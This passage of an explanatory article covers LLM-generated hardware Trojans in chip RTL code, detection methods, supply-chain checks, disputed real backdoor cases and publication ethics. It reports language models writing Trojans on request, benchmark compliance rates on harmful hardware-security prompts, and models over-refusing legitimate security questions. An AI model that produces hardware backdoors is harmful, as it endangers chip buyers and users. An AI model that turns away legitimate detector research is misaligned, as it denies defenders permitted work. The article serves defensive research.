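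It is also unclear how many of the 17,000 Trojans work. The paper calls the designs validated but describes no simulations in which the Trojans activate. In GHOST's trial, about half of the attempts failed. A broken Trojan may be easier or harder to detect than a working one.

TrojanLoC can also point to suspicious lines. With a few neighbouring lines as context, it scored an F1 of 0.87 to 0.89 on the Trojan lines, up from about 0.81 without that context. It consistently ranked the real Trojan lines among the 3–5% most suspicious. An engineer could therefore check a short list instead of the whole file, and would spend much less time on a false alarm.

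### Detection after synthesis

Both *TrojanWhisper* and TrojanLoC need RTL code, but an inspector further down the supply chain than GHOST's attacker may have only the netlist. TrojanSAINT works on netlists, but in the TrojanLoC experiment it flagged more than two-thirds of the clean designs, and 21% of the designs couldn't be synthesized for it.

In a contest at the 2025 ICCAD conference, the chip design software company Cadence asked contestants to find Trojans in a netlist without a golden reference. The Trojans had been inserted at the RTL stage. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026) reports that a method based on BERT, an older language model, was only moderately good at locating the Trojans in the contest's hidden test cases. The paper finds that RTL Trojans leave stable patterns in the netlist after synthesis, so it proposes rules for particular kinds of Trojan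 instead. If GHOST's Trojans leave such patterns too, a foundry could look for them without seeing the RTL code.

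## What the results mean for the chip supply chain

A language model gives an attacker speed and skill, but it doesn't provide access to the RTL code or get the finished chip past other companies' checks. In GHOST's scenario, the strongest defence is to compare the integrator's version of the core with the designer's clean copy, but normally only the integrator has both.

### What the attacker still needs

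Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose retrained detector found seven of GHOST's 14 Trojans, assume a wider range of attackers in *TrojanGYM* than the GHOST researchers do. These include IP vendors, contractors and tool providers, as long as they can read and change the Verilog files. The attacker does not control the foundry in either scenario.

How much a language model helps depends on the attacker. A dishonest IP vendor already knows its own core, so the model mainly saves it time. A contractor who has never seen the core also gets an explanation of it and a suggested place for the Trojan. The model probably makes the most difference to a single employee who has access to the files but couldn't have written a Trojan alone. But that employee is also the easiest to catch, because their honest employer still has the core as the vendor delivered it and could find every change with a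 line-by-line comparison.

GHOST takes only one or two seconds per attempt, but it saves the attacker less time than that suggests because every result still has to be tested. The attacker also needs a way to use the Trojan once the chip is in a product. Four of the 14 working Trojans have an added input, which does nothing until the integrator connects it to something else on the chip. GHOST doesn't automate this second change, which is made outside the core.

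### Comparing the two versions

The foundry and the buyer have no golden reference, as Faruque and colleagues point out, but the designer of the core does:

| Party | Has the clean core | Has the altered RTL code |
|---|---|---|
| Designer of the core | Yes | Only if the integrator provides it |
| Integrator (the attacker) | Yes | Yes |
| Foundry | No | Usually not, since it works from the layout |
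| Buyer of the finished chip | No | No |

A customer who commissions a chip could require access to the RTL code in the contract. The integrator might reasonably object to showing one vendor a design that contains other vendors' cores, so an independent auditor would probably have to do the comparison.

Equivalence checking is the best tool for comparing two versions of a design. The checker pairs every register and output in one version with its counterpart in the other. For each pair, it uses a solver to search for a combination of inputs and stored values that would make the two differ. The solver either returns an example or proves that there is none. For the adder described earlier, it would return the one pair of inputs that activates the Trojan, without trying every other pair. It also doesn't have to wait for a counter to fill up, because the search covers every value the counter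 could hold.

Chip companies already use this method to confirm that synthesis hasn't changed a design. That check wouldn't expose GHOST's attacker, because it compares the netlist with the integrator's RTL code, which already contains the Trojan. To expose the attacker, the netlist has to be compared with the designer's original code.

Judging by their descriptions in the journal version's appendix, at least 13 of GHOST's 14 Trojans change an output or add a new one, so a complete check against the original design should expose them. The other Trojan leaks part of an encryption key, but its description doesn't specify where the key goes. The GHOST researchers didn't run such a check.

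Equivalence checking can miss a Trojan that leaks a key through power consumption while every output stays correct. It also reports legitimate changes, such as test circuits the integrator added, and somebody has to account for each one. If the integrator has moved registers to make the circuit faster, they no longer match those in the original design, and the check becomes much harder.

Size is another problem. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, inserted Trojan-like circuits into netlists with up to 9.7 million connections and ran equivalence checking on the results. The checking took less than three minutes for a netlist with 2.2 million connections. But they had made the changes themselves, so they could set the checker to ignore the rest of the chip. An auditor wouldn't know where to look and would have to check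 the whole core, although one core is usually much smaller than a whole chip.

Digital signatures and access logs are cheaper but weaker. If the designer signs the core's files, anyone who receives them later can tell whether they have changed. But a foundry receives a layout, and the signature can't prove that the layout came from the signed files. Somebody the customer trusts would have to repeat the synthesis from those files and compare the results. Access logs record who changed which file and when, which can help a company find a rogue employee, but the company can alter its own logs unless somebody outside holds a copy.

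None of this works if the IP vendor is the attacker, as in one version of Sreekumar and colleagues' scenario, because a clean original may never have existed.

### Checking the altered version alone

Some checks need no clean copy. Comparing the core's inputs and outputs with its data sheet would expose the four Trojans that add an input. Six others activate in ordinary use, so a longer simulation with realistic data would probably expose them. The slowest takes about 10 milliseconds, or a million clock cycles, to activate, which is manageable to simulate for a small core. Together, these two checks would leave four of the 14 Trojans undetected.

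Both are ordinary engineering work, but in GHOST's scenario the company that would normally do this work is the attacker. The customer would have to obtain the RTL code and either do the work itself or pay someone else to do it.

Random testing has almost no chance of finding the other four Trojans, because their triggers are extremely rare. Formal verification could in principle find them. An engineer writes down a property that the circuit must always have, and a tool tries to prove it for every possible input. All four deny service, so the property could be quite simple, such as that a memory must always answer a valid request.

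Popryho and colleagues explain that proofs require a great deal of computation for large circuits that go through long sequences of steps. Writing a full set of properties takes a lot of work, and a Trojan that violates none of them will pass verification. When a proof fails, engineers may still have to search a large part of the circuit for the cause.

Faruque and colleagues give similar reasons for using simulation instead. They expected formal verification of AES-128 to be intractable, and it would have required writing separate properties for each type of Trojan. The second reason applies to researchers who want to confirm that a particular Trojan works. A defender, who knows nothing about the Trojan, would write properties for the core and could reuse them for every chip that contains that core.

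### Testing finished chips

The buyer of a finished chip has neither version of the code. Buyers are often in this position. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 report that around 98% of the microelectronic components in defence applications are off-the-shelf products.

COVERT is a method for testing off-the-shelf processors without a golden reference. It assumes that an attacker will build a trigger from rare events inside the processor, such as a particular kind of memory error. Processors that run the same instructions share many of these events, so a tester can study an open-source processor to learn which ones to look for.

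The researchers first ran ordinary programs on a simulated open-source processor and measured how rare each internal signal was. For a one-bit signal, they defined rarity as

θ = min(p₀, p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of the time that the signal spends at 0 and at 1. A signal that is at 1 for 2% of the time has a θ of 0.02. A language model then described the event behind each rare signal and wrote a program to make it happen. If the program failed, the model received the error and tried again. This feedback, together with a better-organized instruction manual, raised the share of events triggered in the processor's control unit from 28% to 62%, and later refinements raised it further.

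Hasan and colleagues then ran the programs on two other open-source processors, which stood in for commercial ones. Among events with a θ of at most 0.05, the programs triggered 253 of 304 (83%) in one processor and 86 of 101 (85%) in the other. The second processor uses a different instruction set, so a language model had to translate the programs first.

These are good results for a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, but they count triggered events rather than detected Trojans. The processors were simulated, so the researchers could see every internal signal. A buyer with a real chip sees only the programs' output, so a Trojan that activates and leaks a key through power consumption could go unnoticed. The researchers also left out signals that never changed during the ordinary programs, although those could make very good triggers. They acknowledge that COVERT isn't exhaustive.

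Even a buyer who activated a Trojan might not recognize it, because the brief fault could have many causes. According to the GHOST appendix, the chip returns to normal operation by itself after 11 of the 14 Trojans are activated, and a reset clears the other three.

A buyer can also look for Trojans by measuring a chip's power consumption, timing or electromagnetic emissions. Popryho and colleagues point out that noise and small manufacturing differences make these measurements less sensitive, and that many of the techniques need a trusted chip for comparison. If the Trojan is in the RTL code, every chip made from that code contains it, so the buyer can't find a clean chip in the same batch.

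### Cases in real chips

As of 2023, Krieg knew of no real hardware Trojan attack. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) found "a striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances" of backdoors, its term for hidden ways into a chip. The survey covers design, manufacturing and assembly, so the finding isn't limited to RTL.

Sahu suggests four reasons: well-designed backdoors are extremely hard to detect, the risk to the attacker is high compared with the payoff, a backdoor can pass for an accidental flaw, and the industry is reluctant to disclose such problems. Three of these would hide attacks that had happened, while the second would mean that few people try. Language models weaken the second reason a little by reducing the engineering time an attack takes. But a company that alters its customers' chips is risking its whole business, and the time saved does little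 to change that.

The best-documented dispute concerns the ProASIC3, a customer-configurable chip that military and aerospace companies use, including in the Boeing 787. In May 2012, a draft paper by Sergei Skorobogatov, of the University of Cambridge, and Christopher Woods became public by accident. They had extracted a secret key by analysing the chip's electrical behaviour. They wrote that an attacker with this key could turn off the chip's security, read the customer's design, reprogram the chip or permanently damage it. They called this the first documented case of a backdoor in a military-grade chip of this kind.

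The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied on 31 May that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", as quoted in Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims*. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company described the feature as an internal test facility, which it disables in every chip it ships. Once a customer programs the chip, only that customer's passcode gives access. SecurityWeek pointed out that this did not establish what kind of device the researchers had tested.

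In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov maintains that the manufacturer inserted a backdoor and that only a new chip design can remove it completely. He writes that Microsemi later confirmed to the researchers that they had found the factory test interface. Some early reports claimed that he had blamed China, which he denies.

Both sides therefore agree that the test interface exists, but they disagree about whether an outsider can access it, and so about whether to call it a backdoor. The interface was the manufacturer's own feature, so we can learn little from the case about integrators who secretly alter another company's core.

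In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on server motherboards made by Supermicro. This better-known case is even further from GHOST's scenario, because it would have been an addition to a circuit board, not a change to a chip's design. The companies involved strongly denied the report, and Sahu notes that no definitive evidence has emerged. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* observes that most reports of hardware backdoors end in similar exchanges of allegation and denial.

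### Refusals by language models

Companies that provide language models could make them refuse to write Trojans. GHOST's prompts openly asked for a Trojan, and all three models still wrote some. Later models may refuse more often. Sreekumar and colleagues kept using GPT-4 because, they wrote, GPT-5 "would refuse" such requests, though they report no test of this. But Claude Opus 4.5, released after GPT-5, wrote Trojans for them.

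*HarmChip* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on harmful hardware-security requests disguised as ordinary engineering work, with 360 prompts at each of two difficulty levels. On the harder set, four models complied less than 10% of the time, while half complied between 47% and 100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied with 12.5% of the harder set and 44% of the easier one. GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and Devstral complied with nearly every request in both sets.

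These percentages show how often another language model judged that an answer complied, not how often an attack would succeed. Nobody compiled or simulated the answers. Hardware backdoors were also only one of 16 topics. The choice of prompts is puzzling too. The researchers say the harder set contains prompts that the three most resistant of six models had complied with, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of those six, then complied with less than 10% of them.

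Wang and colleagues also conclude that models refuse too many legitimate security questions. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how often it happens. Such refusals would hinder people who build Trojan detectors, because they need Trojans to train them on.

Another reason refusals are a weak barrier is that Llama 4 Maverick and Devstral have downloadable weights, so a company can run them on its own computers, where the developer can't monitor or block their use. Faruque and colleagues note that even some consumer hardware can run Llama 3 70B, the weakest of their three models.

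### Publishing the Trojans

Researchers who generate Trojans also have to decide what to release. In the preprint, Faruque and colleagues linked to a public repository of GHOST's benchmarks. In the journal version a year later, they followed advice from their institution's research compliance office and offered the infected designs and netlists only to "verified academic and industry researchers" who ask for them. They also printed the complete prompt template in an appendix to that version and promised to release the scripts. Sreekumar and colleagues released all their code, including the part that revises a Trojan after a detector catches it.

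There is a good case for publishing Trojans like GHOST's. Krieg could test the Trust-Hub benchmarks, and show that most were ineffective, only because anyone can download them. Sreekumar and colleagues likewise needed access to GHOST's Trojans to retest them with a better detector. An attacker gains little from 14 Trojans in small, public circuits, because the real target will be a different design.

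The case against publication is stronger for tools than for examples. Prompts and scripts work on any design the attacker has, and nobody can recall them after publication. GHOST's journal version restricts the example benchmarks but prints the more dangerous tools. The restriction may not achieve much, since anyone could have copied the benchmarks from the public repository, but it could still reduce the chance that somebody builds an infected core into a real product by mistake.

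Popryho and colleagues consider it risky to release malicious RTL code, so as a compromise they offer netlists with circuits that resemble Trojans but are supposed to leave the chip's behaviour unchanged. These would give detector developers realistic test cases that are safe to share. However, the safety check holds the trigger at its inactive value, so it proves only that the chip behaves normally while the trigger is off, and a real Trojan would pass it too.
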